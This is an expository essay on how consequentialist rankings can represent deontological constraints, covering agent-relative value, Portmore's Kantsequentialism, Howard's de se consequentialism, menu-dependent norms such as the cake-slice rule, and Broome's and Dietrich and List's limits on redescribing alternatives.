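In another case the ranking is too strict. The driver has fallen from the trolley and stands beside a switch that would turn it towards one person instead of five. If nothing changes, the driver's earlier act will have killed the five, so refraining scores −50 and turning the trolley scores −100, but Kamm thinks the driver may turn the trolley. To match both judgements, the model must give different weights to different ways of killing, counting toppling someone as much worse than redirecting a trolley. This is formally easy, but each adjustment makes the ranking look more like a record of the verdicts and less like an independent account of what is better.

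Time-relativity also makes a person's rankings at different times inconsistent. In the second row of the table, you may not kill the one today, according to today's ranking. If you refrain and then kill two people tomorrow, tomorrow's ranking will put that outcome at −200 and the outcome in which you killed the one today at −10. You will then rank the wrong act above the right one. A defender of constraints can accept this, since the constraint concerns what you do now and not how you will later judge it. Someone who thinks the numbers measure how good the outcomes are will find it harder to accept. S. Andrew Schroeder quotes Christopher Woodard's complaint that such a theory must assign greatly different values to morally similar acts, depending on who performs them and when.

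Some constraints need a smaller difference in weight between present and future violations. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, thinks that you may break a promise to help a friend move if doing so stops you from breaking a comparable promise on each of five later occasions. A present violation of such a promise must then count at most five times as much as a future one. Johnson's view requires a larger multiple for killing.

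### From evaluator-relative value to Kantsequentialism

Portmore traces the repair to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who proposed in the early 1980s that the value of a state of affairs can depend on the position of the person evaluating it, including that person's own part in bringing it about. Dreier's *Structures of normative theories* (1993) then argued that the distinction between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories, and that confusing the two distinctions leads to logical errors. Brown explains that Dreier wanted to free defenders of common-sense morality from the stigma of saying that people must sometimes do less good than they could. If value is agent-relative, these defenders can say that everyone should do what is best.

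In 2004 Jennie Louise concluded that the remaining choice is between "value-neutralists" and "value-relativists". Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, turned the repair into a general method of taking whatever a theory treats as relevant to right and wrong and making it relevant to the ranking of outcomes instead. Portmore's 2011 book, *Commonsense Consequentialism*, went further. In a review with the same title, Hurley describes the book's core as a conception of practical reason rather than a particular theory of value.

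Portmore now defends Kantsequentialism, which joins an agent-relative ranking to a Kantian account of value. The theory ranks prospects, where an act's prospect is the set of worlds it might bring about, with a probability for each. Morality determines which ends you must have, and your ends determine which prospects you ought to prefer. An act is permissible if and only if there is no available alternative whose prospect you ought to prefer. In the current version, everyone must have four ends: showing respect for persons, promoting the impersonal good, being partial within certain relationships, and avoiding the risk of disaster. People may add ends of their own.

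In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore answers critics who say that consequentialists treat people as replaceable containers for happiness. On his Kantian account, the value of persons calls for respecting those who exist, not producing as many of them as possible. Other critics object that agent-relative rankings ground constraints in the agent's wish for clean hands, when the reason not to kill someone lies in the victim. Portmore responds with a two-step explanation in a Daily Nous guest post, *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*. Refraining from using someone as a mere means is right because no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, and its outcome has this rank because persons are ends in themselves and we owe them respect. The second step brings in the victim, but someone who thinks that the victim's status directly makes the killing wrong will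 ask why the explanation needs a ranking at all.

Portmore answers that the ranking has three advantages over side-constraints, the first of which is simplicity. A person who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still feel some regret, which suggests that keeping promises is one of the ends people ought to have. Believers in side-constraints should also accept that, other things being equal, people ought to do what best achieves such ends. Portmore argues that these two claims yield all the right verdicts, so side-constraints add nothing. But they do so only if the ends have the right weights. Portmore therefore has to specify how much each end matters at each time, much as a defender of side-constraints has to specify exactly which acts the constraint rules out, so part of the gain in simplicity is only apparent.

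The second advantage of these rankings is that they fit a plausible picture of action. People who act intentionally aim at something, so it seems they should do whatever best achieves the aims they ought to have. Portmore finds this very hard to deny, and thinks that constraints look paradoxical unless keeping them serves some end. But Nozick's distinction between goals and side-constraints was meant to challenge this picture.

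The third advantage concerns cases in which there is no fact about whether someone has broken a constraint. At a party, Lupe said that she would vote for Candidate X, but it is indeterminate whether she was sober enough to make a promise. She did not vote for X, and a better candidate won. If the constraint forbids breaking promises, it is indeterminate whether she did wrong. On Portmore's theory, one of her ends is that it be determinately true that she has broken no promise, and another is to make the world better. She acted permissibly if the second end is at least as important as the first, and wrongly otherwise.

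A defender of side-constraints could reply that the constraint forbids only acts that make it determinately true that one has broken a promise. Portmore objects that Lupe would then have no reason to vote for X, although what she said at the party seems to give her one. This is a real difficulty, but Portmore's own solution depends on there being a fact about which of Lupe's ends is more important. Anyone who shares Brink's doubts about exact thresholds may think that which end is more important is sometimes indeterminate too.

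### Whether relative goodness is a kind of goodness

Much of consequentialism's appeal comes from the thought that it is never wrong to do what is best. Mark Schroeder argued in 2007 that agent-relative theories cannot claim this appeal, because "good relative to me" is neither the same as "good" nor closely related to it. Howard asks what the relative notion could mean. If it means good *for* me, the theory becomes egoism, the view that people should promote their own interests. If it is a separate notion, critics say that people have no ordinary grasp of it, just as they have no ordinary grasp of something's being orange relative to a person.

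Defenders have replied by connecting relative value to attitudes. Suikkanen, in *Consequentialism, Constraints and the Good-Relative-To*, explains both ordinary and relative value in terms of what it is fitting for people to favour. On an account of this kind, an outcome is good relative to you if it is fitting for you to favour it, and good without qualification if it is fitting for everyone to favour it. S. Andrew Schroeder reports that Dreier and Portmore also argue that the two notions are connected closely enough to preserve the original appeal.

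Portmore's more recent work relies less on goodness. Parents should prefer that their own child be saved rather than a stranger, even if saving the stranger would be slightly better impersonally. Portmore adopts Philippa Foot's point that it can be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one, and concludes that people should do what they ought to prefer.

Ranking outcomes by what the agent ought to prefer makes sense of agent-relative rankings without appealing to a mysterious kind of goodness, since people understand the idea that parents should care more about their own children. But it replaces the thought that made consequentialism attractive, that it can't be wrong to do what is best, with the claim that it can't be wrong to do what one ought to prefer. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, especially if people ought sometimes to prefer what is worse.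 Mark Schroeder's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses the appeal of the first claim to support the second. Portmore can avoid it by arguing for the second claim directly, and the argument about the aims of action is an attempt to do so.

*Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019) proposes that a moral theory is implausible if there could be a situation in which everyone has more reason to prefer the result of everyone acting wrongly to the result of everyone acting rightly. Nair's case of the two strangers with buttons shows how agent-relative rankings produce such situations. With the weights of 10 and 1, A should press whatever B does, because pressing raises A's score from −11 to −3 if B does not press, and from −30 to −22 if B does. The same holds for B. Each therefore scores −22 when both act rightly, compared with −11 when both act wrongly.

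Believers in side-constraints must also tell both strangers to press, but they can say that the constraint limits what each stranger does even when the joint result is worse. An agent-relative consequentialist explains the duty to press by what each stranger ought to prefer, and so has to add that both ought to prefer the result in which neither does their duty.

### One ranking of world-and-person pairs

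A modeller can use one ranking of more finely described items instead of giving each agent a separate ranking. The philosopher Schwarz proposes assigning value to items that distinguish between people and times within a world as well as between worlds. Schwarz prefers this approach because agent-relative theories are universal. A theory that prohibits killing ten people to prevent the killing of eleven requires the same thing of everyone, so it seems wrong to describe it as giving each person a different set of values.

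Brown develops a version of this idea that ranks pairs of worlds and people. The pair ⟨*x*, *i*⟩ stands for world *x* from the position of person *i*. A single ranking covers all the pairs, and each agent *i* chooses the world *x* for which ⟨*x*, *i*⟩ ranks highest. For example, to represent a theory that values only respect for rights, the modeller ranks ⟨*x*, *i*⟩ at least as high as ⟨*y*, *j*⟩ when *i* violates no more rights in *x* than *j* violates in *y*. Brown compares this to a race in which all the runners have the same goal, winning, but what counts as achieving it differs for each runner.

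Brown then proves that a rightness function that maximises one such ranking always maximises more than one. Suppose that there are two agents, *a* and *b*. Start with any ranking that gives the right verdicts and make two new ones:

- In the first, keep the order of all the pairs that contain *a* and the order of all the pairs that contain *b*, but place every *b* pair above every *a* pair.
- In the second, keep the same two orders, but place every *a* pair above every *b* pair.

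When *a* chooses, only pairs containing *a* matter, and both new rankings order those pairs the same way. The same is true of *b*. Both rankings therefore give the original verdicts, although they differ on every comparison between the two people.

The proof also works with numerical scores. Your scores for *p* and *q* are −10 and −1, and the other killer's are −1 and −10. Adding 1,000 to both of the other killer's scores changes no verdict, but it makes that killer's violation look far better than yours. If the pairs also include times, the scores at each moment can be shifted in the same way, because nobody makes today's choice from tomorrow's position.

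Brown concludes that agent-relative theories are coherent, but that they are better understood as requiring each person to maximise something different, so they do not require everyone to maximise a single thing, the good. This conclusion depends on Brown's definition of the good as whatever a person would maximise by following the theory's verdicts. Someone with independent grounds for comparing your violation with the other killer's could use those grounds to choose among the rankings.

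### First-personal outcomes

Howard's theory, de se consequentialism, keeps agent-neutral value and changes the outcomes instead. "De se" thoughts are thoughts about oneself as oneself, such as "I am thirsty". Howard starts from subjective consequentialism, which evaluates outcomes as they appear to the agent. Lois Lane has one phone call to save the world and does not know that Clark Kent is Superman. Suppose rescue by Superman is worth 10 to her and rescue by Clark is worth 1. She thinks each man's phone number has a 99% chance of reaching him and a 1% chance of reaching the other. Calling Superman's number has an expected value of 9.91, and calling Clark's has 1.09. The same man will answer either call, but the two outcomes differ in value for Lois because she thinks of them differently.

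A killing can likewise appear to its agent as "my killing someone", and Howard holds that only the agent can think of it in this way. Write I<sub>H</sub> for Hans's killing as Hans thinks of it, and similarly for Franz and Jens. Hans chooses between I<sub>H</sub> and J&F, Franz between I<sub>F</sub> and H&J, and Jens between I<sub>J</sub> and H&F. One agent-neutral ranking now forbids all three to kill:

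J&F = H&F = H&J > I<sub>H</sub> = I<sub>J</sub> = I<sub>F</sub>

The earlier contradiction does not arise, because an agent's killing, thought of as their own, does not appear on anyone else's menu. But an onlooker would still think one killing by Hans is better than two by Jens and Franz. It follows that H is better than I<sub>H</sub>, although both represent the same killing.

This looks like a mistake, since thinking about an event differently does not change the event. Howard replies that the outcomes in the theory are representations, and that two paintings of the same landscape can differ in beauty. The analogy shows that the position is consistent, but it gives little reason to believe that a killing is worse when its agent thinks of it as "mine". Howard does not claim that this is plausible on its own, but argues that anyone who accepts both constraints and agent-neutral consequentialism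 should accept it.

Howard also argues that every theory with constraints gives special importance to first-personal thought. Suppose a person accepts that a certain author must never kill, without realising that they are that author. If they believe the author will kill someone unless they themselves kill, the rule seems to permit them to kill. A constraint has to be addressed to each agent as "you yourself must not kill", whoever they are, and not merely forbid some named person to kill.

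The proposal has limits as a model of public choice. A policy-maker can think of killings by other people only in the third person, so these private disvalues disappear from the policy-maker's point of view. Howard accepts this but attributes it to constraints themselves. Howard also leaves out time, but suggests that the same treatment would extend to it. The theory would need outcomes that are private to a moment as well as to a person in order to forbid killing one person now to avoid killing two later.

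Howard says that Brown mistakenly overlooked this privacy. If agents can choose only from their own outcomes, no two agents face the same menu in the way that made *p* and *q* a problem. This answers the argument from agent neutrality, and Brown had already conceded that restricting the menus could do this.

It does not by itself answer the proof that there are many suitable rankings. The three menus settle only three comparisons, so the following ranking gives the same verdicts as Howard's:

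J&F > I<sub>H</sub> > H&F > I<sub>J</sub> > H&J > I<sub>F</sub>

Other menus could settle more comparisons, but nobody ever chooses between I<sub>H</sub> and I<sub>F</sub>.

If the constraint is outweighable, Howard's approach can do better than Brown's pairs at comparing different agents' killings. Suppose that ten killings by strangers exactly balance Hans's own killing, and also exactly balance Franz's. Those ten killings are a public outcome that both men can face, so I<sub>H</sub> and I<sub>F</sub> each tie with it and therefore with each other. Brown's pairs provide no such link, because the ten killings paired with Hans and the ten killings paired with Franz are different items. An absolute constraint removes the link from Howard's approach, because every private killing then ranks below every public outcome, and the verdicts don't determine how the private killings compare. Howard's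 own theory takes this absolute form. A principle that all agents' violations are equally bad would settle the comparison, but it would have to come from outside the verdicts, and it could be added to Brown's pairs just as well.

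## Permissions that depend on the menu, and redescribing the alternatives

Agent-relative rankings allow different verdicts for two people who face the same menu, but they do not help when a theory gives one person verdicts on two menus and no single ranking fits both verdicts. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, drew attention to everyday rules with this effect. Dietrich and List present one of them, the norm that a dinner-party guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. Given a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium or the small one. Once the big slice is gone, the medium slice is the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one.

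### No ranking of slices gives both verdicts

Call the slices *b*, *m* and *s*. With only one agent to consider, the norm gives R({*b*, *m*, *s*}) = {*m*, *s*} and R({*m*, *s*}) = {*s*}. Suppose some ranking of the slices gave both results.

1. The norm permits *m* when all three slices are available, so *m* is in top({*b*, *m*, *s*}).
2. By the definition of top, *m* is at least as good as *b*, *m* and *s*.
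3. So *m* is at least as good as everything on the smaller menu {*m*, *s*}.
4. So *m* is in top({*m*, *s*}), and the model permits *m* there. But the norm forbids it.

The argument assumes neither completeness nor transitivity, so dropping those requirements on the ranking does not help. Permitting every slice that no other slice beats does not help either. If none of the three slices is better than *m*, then *s* is not better than *m* when only those two remain, so the rule would still permit *m*. The cake norm violates dominance, as satisficing does, but unlike satisficing it cannot be represented by an incomplete ranking.

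### Why the other alternatives matter

A guest who takes the medium slice on one occasion and leaves it on another is following one simple rule both times. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without looking beyond the choices themselves, to things like the person's objectives, values or norms.

Not every such reversal threatens a ranking. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you in for tea and you accept. If the acquaintance had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have gone home. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, attribute this kind of reversal to information, since the second offer changes what you believe about your host. The problem disappears if we ask only which choice is right given what would actually result, as Brown does, because tea with a cocaine user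 and tea with someone else are different outcomes that an ordinary ranking can separate. At the dinner party, by contrast, you learn nothing new about the medium slice when the big one goes, and your choice changes because the rule itself refers to the other slices.

Some moral claims work like the cake norm, because whether you wrong someone can depend on what else you could have done for them. Dietrich and List discuss a case inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin. You can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these options produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare. It may seem right to help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, because each choice produces more welfare. Yet it seems disrespectful to let the one die to spare others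 a very slight impairment. These three verdicts form a cycle, so no transitive ranking of the options matches them. The dying person has a claim that the billions' tiny benefits cannot defeat, but this claim counts against helping the billions only when you could have cured that person instead.

It can also matter who makes the choice. Taking the biggest slice of cake is greedy, but accepting it from the host is not, even though you eat the same slice.

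### Comprehensive outcomes and "as if" preferences

The usual reply is that "the medium slice" is a poor description of the alternative. The norm forbids taking the biggest slice on offer, and you do that by choosing *m* from two slices but not by choosing it from three. The argument above then fails at step 3, because the alternative you may choose from the larger menu is not on the smaller one.

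Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) developed this reply into a general account of how preferences can depend on the process of choice, including the identity of the chooser. A culmination outcome is only the final result, such as eating the medium slice. A comprehensive outcome also includes how the result came about, so it can record who chose and what they passed over. Someone who prefers more cake to less can still prefer taking a small slice politely to taking a medium slice greedily.

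Sen also considered people who impose constraints on themselves. Faced with a menu *A*, such a person excludes whatever the constraint forbids and chooses what they like best from the remaining permissible set, *K*(*A*). An economist can describe the same choice without mentioning a constraint by constructing an "as if" preference that ranks everything in *K*(*A*) above everything outside it and otherwise keeps the person's original order. The best alternative in *A* under the "as if" preference is then the best alternative in *K*(*A*) under the original one. This always works if *K*(*A*) contains at least one alternative.

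The construction produces a ranking for one menu at a time. If a constraint rules out the same alternatives wherever they appear, the modeller can place them at the bottom of one ranking and use it for every menu that contains something permissible. The cake norm rules out *m* on one menu and not on another, so the modeller needs either a different "as if" ranking of slices for each menu or a ranking of comprehensive outcomes. Brown's theorem shows that one "as if" ranking works for all of a person's menus if and only if the permissions satisfy dominance and every menu contains a permissible alternative.

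For Sen the equivalence is only formal. One guest may want the big slice but hold back, while another is happy to leave it for someone else. The same "as if" preference describes both. If the host tells everyone to ignore their manners, the first guest will probably take the big slice, and an economist could not have predicted this from the "as if" preference alone.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, represent a norm separately from the ranking, as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an alternative that the norm forbids on that menu. The ranking has to explain only the choice among the remaining alternatives. For the cake norm, the list includes *b* on {*b*, *m*, *s*} and *m* on {*m*, *s*}, and a ranking on which all slices tie explains the choices among the slices that are still permitted. This closely resembles Nozick's rule of maximising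 a goal among the acts that violate no constraint.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people in this model never break the norm. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years might take the last mango from the tray, although they would leave the last pear. To represent a constraint that can be outweighed, a model has to let it compete with other considerations. The model is also too flexible if the list may contain any pairs. A modeller can then list everything a theory forbids, rank all alternatives equally, and match any theory that always permits something.

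### When redescription rules nothing out

Comprehensive outcomes carry a similar risk. Suppose the modeller writes the whole menu into each alternative, so that taking the medium slice is ⟨*m*, {*b*, *m*, *s*}⟩ on one occasion and ⟨*m*, {*m*, *s*}⟩ on the other. If the verdicts depend on the agent, the description can name the agent too. Then no alternative appears in more than one choice situation. For any theory without moral dilemmas, Nozick's "gimmicky" function, which assigns 1 to whatever is permitted and 0 to whatever is forbidden, gives a single ranking that matches the theory's verdicts. Dietrich and List extend the result to theories with dilemmas by allowing an alternative not to be at least as good as itself.

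Dominance applies to verdicts on menus that share two alternatives, and after this redescription no two menus share any. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, violating the usual consistency conditions becomes logically impossible. Even a rule that lets you take the medium slice only when the number of slices is odd has a ranking, just as the cake norm does. We therefore learn nothing about a theory of rights from the fact that it has a ranking in this sense.

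Bhattacharyya and colleagues' own method includes less in the description. For each alternative, the modeller specifies when choosing it from one menu is the same, in the respects that matter, as choosing it from another, and treats the two choices as different alternatives only when they differ in those respects. For the cake norm, all that matters is whether a slice is the biggest on offer. A single ranking then works for every menu, with all slices taken when a bigger one is available tied at the top and all slices taken as the biggest tied below them.

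This ranking of redescribed slices still excludes some rules. Suppose that a giant slice *g* sometimes replaces *b*. Both *m* and *s* are slices with a bigger one available, whether the menu is {*b*, *m*, *s*} or {*g*, *m*, *s*}, so their descriptions do not change. No ranking can therefore permit only *m* from the first menu and only *s* from the second. But which rules the method excludes depends entirely on which respects matter, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues take that as given. If the modeller distinguishes every choice from every other, the triviality returns.

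### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains it using Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice replies that staying at home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Once he divides staying at home into two alternatives, his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

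home rather than Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home rather than mountaineering

If people may always make this kind of reply, transitivity never rules out any pattern of choices. Broome therefore suggested that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the risk of looking cowardly does not justify a preference, staying at home is a single alternative and Maurice is irrational. Broome also offered a version that lets Maurice distinguish the two ways of staying at home but requires him to be indifferent between them.

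Broome's principle handles the medical case well. There is good reason to distinguish helping the billions when you could have cured the dying person from helping them when your only other option was to help the 10,000. In the first case, the person you passed over has a serious complaint. The principle also excludes the rule about odd numbers of slices, because an odd number of options gives nobody a reason to prefer anything.

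Broome's principle is harder to apply when you can kill one person to stop someone else from killing two. To represent the side-constraint view, a modeller needs to distinguish a killing by you from a similar killing by the other killer. Defenders of agent-relative rankings think this difference justifies a preference, but utilitarians of rights think it does not. Applying the principle requires a view about whether agents should care specially about their own violations, so it cannot be a neutral test of whether constraints fit a ranking.

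The modeller could avoid taking sides by applying the standards of whichever theory is being modelled. This works for robust constraints, but not for quiet ones, which govern what people do but not what they should hope for. Someone who accepts a quiet constraint thinks the difference between the two killings is a reason to refrain, but not a reason to prefer either outcome. Broome's principle would then treat the killings as the same kind of outcome, so the ranking could not express the constraint.

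Broome was arguing against the Humean view that any consistent preferences are rational. A Humean cannot accept the principle, because it rules out particular preferences. Dreier proposed that Humeans instead test whether Maurice would prefer home-rather-than-Rome to mountaineering if he could somehow choose between them. If he would, he does care about what he is turning down. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because she gets homesick in Rome whenever she could have stayed at home. Her choices make sense, but nothing suggests that she would pass Dreier's test. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory cannot be used to judge whether the description of a problem is legitimate, because it assumes that the description captures everything relevant to the agent.

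### A model with properties instead of richer alternatives

Dietrich and List leave the alternatives as they are and represent the moral distinctions separately. They assign properties to pairs of an alternative and a context, which includes the menu and can also include the agent and other circumstances. Whether a meal is vegetarian depends only on the meal, but whether it has the most calories of any on the menu depends on the other meals too.

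A theory then has two parts. The relevance function gives the set *N*(*K*) of properties that matter in context *K*. The weighing relation, written ⊵, says which sets of properties weigh at least as much as which others. If *N*(*x*, *K*) is the set of relevant properties that *x* has in *K*, the permitted alternatives are those whose sets weigh at least as much as every rival's:

R(*K*) = {*x* available in *K* : *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every *y* available in *K*}

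The cake norm and the two opposing views about rights can all take this form.

| Theory | Properties that matter | Weighing relation |
|---|---|---|
| Cake norm | Being the biggest slice on offer | The empty set outweighs the set containing this property, and each set ties with itself. |
| Utilitarianism of rights | One for each right that anyone would violate | Smaller sets outweigh larger ones, and sets of equal size tie. |
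| Strict rights theory | One for each right that the agent would violate | The empty set weighs at least as much as every set, including itself. No other set weighs at least as much as anything. |

When all three slices are available, *b* has the relevant property and *m* and *s* do not, so the norm permits *m* and *s*. When *b* is unavailable, *m* has the property, so only *s* is permissible. The model can therefore represent the same slice, *m*, as permissible in one context and not in the other.

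In the killing case, there is one violation if you kill and two if you refrain, so the utilitarian of rights requires you to kill. The strict theory counts only your own violations, so killing has one relevant property and refraining has none, and you must refrain. Dietrich and List's version of the utilitarianism of rights also counts only the agent's violations, so it would require you to refrain. The table includes violations by anyone, to match Nozick's version.

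The strict theory also produces dilemmas. Only the empty set of violations weighs at least as much as itself, so if every alternative violates a right, the theory forbids them all. A complete ranking cannot forbid every alternative.

An option's properties can depend on who is choosing, just as they can depend on the menu. In Dietrich and List's version of a case from Bernard Williams, an army captain will kill ten innocent people unless Jim kills one of them. The outcome in which the captain kills the ten has the property "the chooser kills someone" when the captain is choosing, but not when Jim is. A theory that gives this property decisive weight forbids the captain to kill the ten and forbids Jim to kill the one, without a separate ranking for each of them.

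For the medical case, Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful. An option is disrespectful if some available alternative would spare someone a loss far greater than any loss that alternative would impose on anyone. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when you could cure the dying person instead. The weighing relation ranks every option that isn't disrespectful above every option that is, and otherwise favours more welfare. This relation is transitive, yet it gives all three verdicts. When all three options are available, it favours helping the 10,000.

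### Where the property model becomes trivial

The model can represent any theory if the modeller may use any property. For example, only one alternative, in only one context, has the property "the alternative is *x* and the context is *K*". Using such properties, the modeller can declare that the properties of permitted alternatives outweigh those of their rivals, and the weighing relation becomes another list of verdicts. Dietrich and List accept this and argue that one must first decide which properties are admissible, perhaps by asking which are natural, simple or salient to people. Broome's principle was meant to guide the same kind of decision.

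Even a short list of ordinary properties can give the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, a model in which only the cup's colour matters predicts the same choice. Schwarz objects that the theory does not informatively explain what makes a property relevant. If we stipulate that the relevant properties are the person's reasons, the model cannot also explain what makes something a reason.

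Schwarz adds that menu-dependence does not require the relevant properties to change from one context to another. Each theory in the table, for example, uses the same properties throughout. Dietrich and List prove that any rightness function their model can represent can be represented using the same relevant properties in every context, although these may need to include properties that an option can have in one context and lack in another. The model can represent the cake norm because "biggest slice on offer" can be true of a slice on one menu and false of it on another.

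## Whether matching verdicts is enough

A ranking can reproduce every verdict of a rights theory and still give the wrong reasons for them, as the model based on the colour of the cup does. A theory built on a ranking that matches every verdict, perhaps an agent-relative one, could be better than the original, the same theory in different words, or only a useful model. S. Andrew Schroeder found a separate argument for each of these views and complained that philosophers had treated them as one movement.

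### A better theory

The intuitive argument comes from Portmore's 2007 paper. Utilitarianism permits killing an innocent person for slightly more happiness, which few people can accept. Yet many who reject it still feel the pull of the thought that it is always permissible to do what is best, which philosophers call the Compelling Idea. The argument aims to keep the thought and lose the killing:

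1. The Compelling Idea is attractive.
2. A consequentialised rights theory captures this idea, because it permits each agent to bring about the outcome that ranks highest for them.
3. It also keeps the plausible verdicts of the original rights theory.
4. Consequentialising the theory sacrifices nothing equally attractive.
5. So the consequentialised theory is more plausible than both utilitarianism and the original.

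Mark Schroeder's objection to relative goodness applies to step 2, while S. Andrew Schroeder concentrates on step 4. A contractualist may find the Compelling Idea attractive but be more attracted to the idea that rightness rests on agreement between people. The consequentialised theory has the same verdicts as the contractualist's but doesn't base rightness on agreement. Since nobody knows how to argue about which of two ideas is more appealing, S. Andrew Schroeder concludes that the argument amounts to a suggestion, which a committed opponent may decline.

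Benjamin Sachs raised another problem in 2010. If a ranking of what each agent ought to prefer matches a rights theory's verdicts, believers in rights can accept that ranking too. They can then accept the Compelling Idea, that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome you ought to prefer, without becoming consequentialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a way to avoid this problem by adding that acts are permissible *because* of the agent's reasons for preferring their outcomes. Believers in rights cannot adopt this version, but it is also much easier to reject than the original, so the argument loses some of its force.

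Portmore wants the most plausible theory overall, so the verdicts need not match perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to construct a ranking. In the "Footian procedure", the modeller places the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden alternatives. In the "coherentist procedure", which Portmore uses, the modeller starts with separate judgements about what people ought to do and what they ought to prefer, and revises both until they agree. Suppose a theory holds that you should turn your daughter in to the police, but it seems that you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't. The Footian procedure keeps the verdict and overrides the judgement about preference, whereas the coherentist procedure may change either. Portmore can therefore deny that the ranking is just a list of verdicts, but to do so he must give up the guarantee that it matches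 the theory's original verdicts.

### The same theory

Dreier's assimilation argument leads to a stronger conclusion:

1. Every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict on every act.
2. Nothing matters in a moral theory except its verdicts.
3. So a theory and its counterpart are the same theory in different notation, and every plausible moral theory is a form of consequentialism.

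On this view, a rights theory and its counterpart differ only in the way that "100 degrees Celsius" and "212 degrees Fahrenheit" do. Step 2 seems false, because moral theories are also meant to explain their verdicts. Dreier defends it with an example from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that equality in an outcome helps make an act right but does not make the outcome good. Someone else might say that equality makes the outcome good and thereby helps make the act right. Equality has the same role in both theories, and Dreier thinks the two people would soon realise they disagreed only about a word.

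Dreier extends this to all theories, though only as a hunch, by drawing on Philippa Foot's idea that we have no notion of a good state of affairs apart from moral thoughts about what to do. If calling an outcome better only means that it is more worth choosing, then any theory about what to choose already implies that people should bring about the best outcome.

If the hunch is correct, the intuitive argument fails. The Compelling Idea would mean only that it is permissible to choose what is worthiest of choice, which is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to change their theory. The consequentialised theory also could not be more plausible than the original, because they would be the same theory. Schroeder concludes that Portmore's and Dreier's arguments cannot both succeed. To answer Mark Schroeder, Portmore has to show that relative goodness keeps the appeal of ordinary goodness,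 while Dreier only has to show that it is a kind of goodness, even if this means revising how people use the word.

Schroeder tests the assimilation argument with a theory that Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Under this theory, people must maximise the total happiness of all living beings, subject to strict side-constraints on what they may do to human beings. They may sacrifice an animal when the benefit to others exceeds the animal's loss, but they may never sacrifice a human being to benefit others.

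Suppose you have three options, which produce 5, 8 and 20 units of happiness, and only the one that produces 20 violates a constraint. The mixed theory requires you to choose the option that produces 8. A matching ranking puts that option first, the 5 second and the 20 last. If the option that produces 5 produced 9 instead, it would move to the top, but the option that violates the constraint would stay last even if it produced 20,000.

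Happiness comes in degrees, and one being's gain can make up for another's loss, whereas the constraint only sorts acts into those that violate it and those that don't. The constraint also rests on the rationality and separateness of persons rather than on the value of happiness. A believer in the mixed theory therefore has a good reason to call only happiness "goodness" and to treat the constraint as a separate factor in choice. Rawls arguably had no such reason for not applying the word to equality.

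On Kamm's view, a constraint that can be outweighed need not come in degrees, even though it has a strength, because the point at which it is outweighed can be written into the constraint itself. For example, if you may kill one person only to save at least fifty, there is an absolute constraint against killing one person to save fewer than fifty.

Dreier could reply that the matching ranking contains both parts of the mixed theory and lacks only the label. This reply works if the word "good" is used only to guide choice. But Schroeder suggests that goodness may also help us assess attitudes such as desire, hope and regret. If you refuse to kill one person to save two, you might reasonably regret that two people died instead of one, without thinking that you should have killed. Your regret would depend on how good the outcomes were, while your choice would also depend on the constraint.

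The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a separate reason to doubt Dreier's hunch, using a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. If you raise both arms, something wonderful will happen. If you raise only your left arm, something dreadful will happen, and otherwise things will be all right. You can raise both, but if you raise your left arm, you will not in fact raise your right. Some philosophers conclude that you should not raise your left arm, because something dreadful would follow. Others conclude that you should, because you ought to raise both arms and raising the left is part of doing so. Both groups rank the outcomes the same way but disagree about what you ought to do, so "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" do not seem to express the same idea.

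### Inviolability

Kamm's explanation of constraints seems especially hard to express in a ranking. As Schroeder reports it, constraints rest on the inviolability of persons, and a person is inviolable if others may not violate them. Inviolability is a moral status that no act can increase or reduce. A murderer violates the victim, but killing the victim remains impermissible, so stopping the murderer prevents a violation without making anyone more inviolable.

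When you can kill one person to save two, your choice changes the number of violations but not anyone's status as inviolable. A ranking of outcomes can penalise violations, but it cannot place either outcome higher for containing more inviolability, because both contain the same amount. Kamm therefore calls inviolability a "non-consequential value". People's status would differ only if morality were different. If morality permitted you to kill the one, all three people would be less inviolable, including the two you saved.

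A consequentialiser's best answer is to concede that nobody can promote inviolability and rely on Portmore's two-step explanation, in which respect for persons determines what you ought to prefer, and what you ought to prefer determines which act is right. Christopher Howard (not the Howard who defends de se consequentialism) argues that if reasons come from the victim's value, they cannot also come from your reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this inference fallacious, because one thing can derive from a second that derives from a third.

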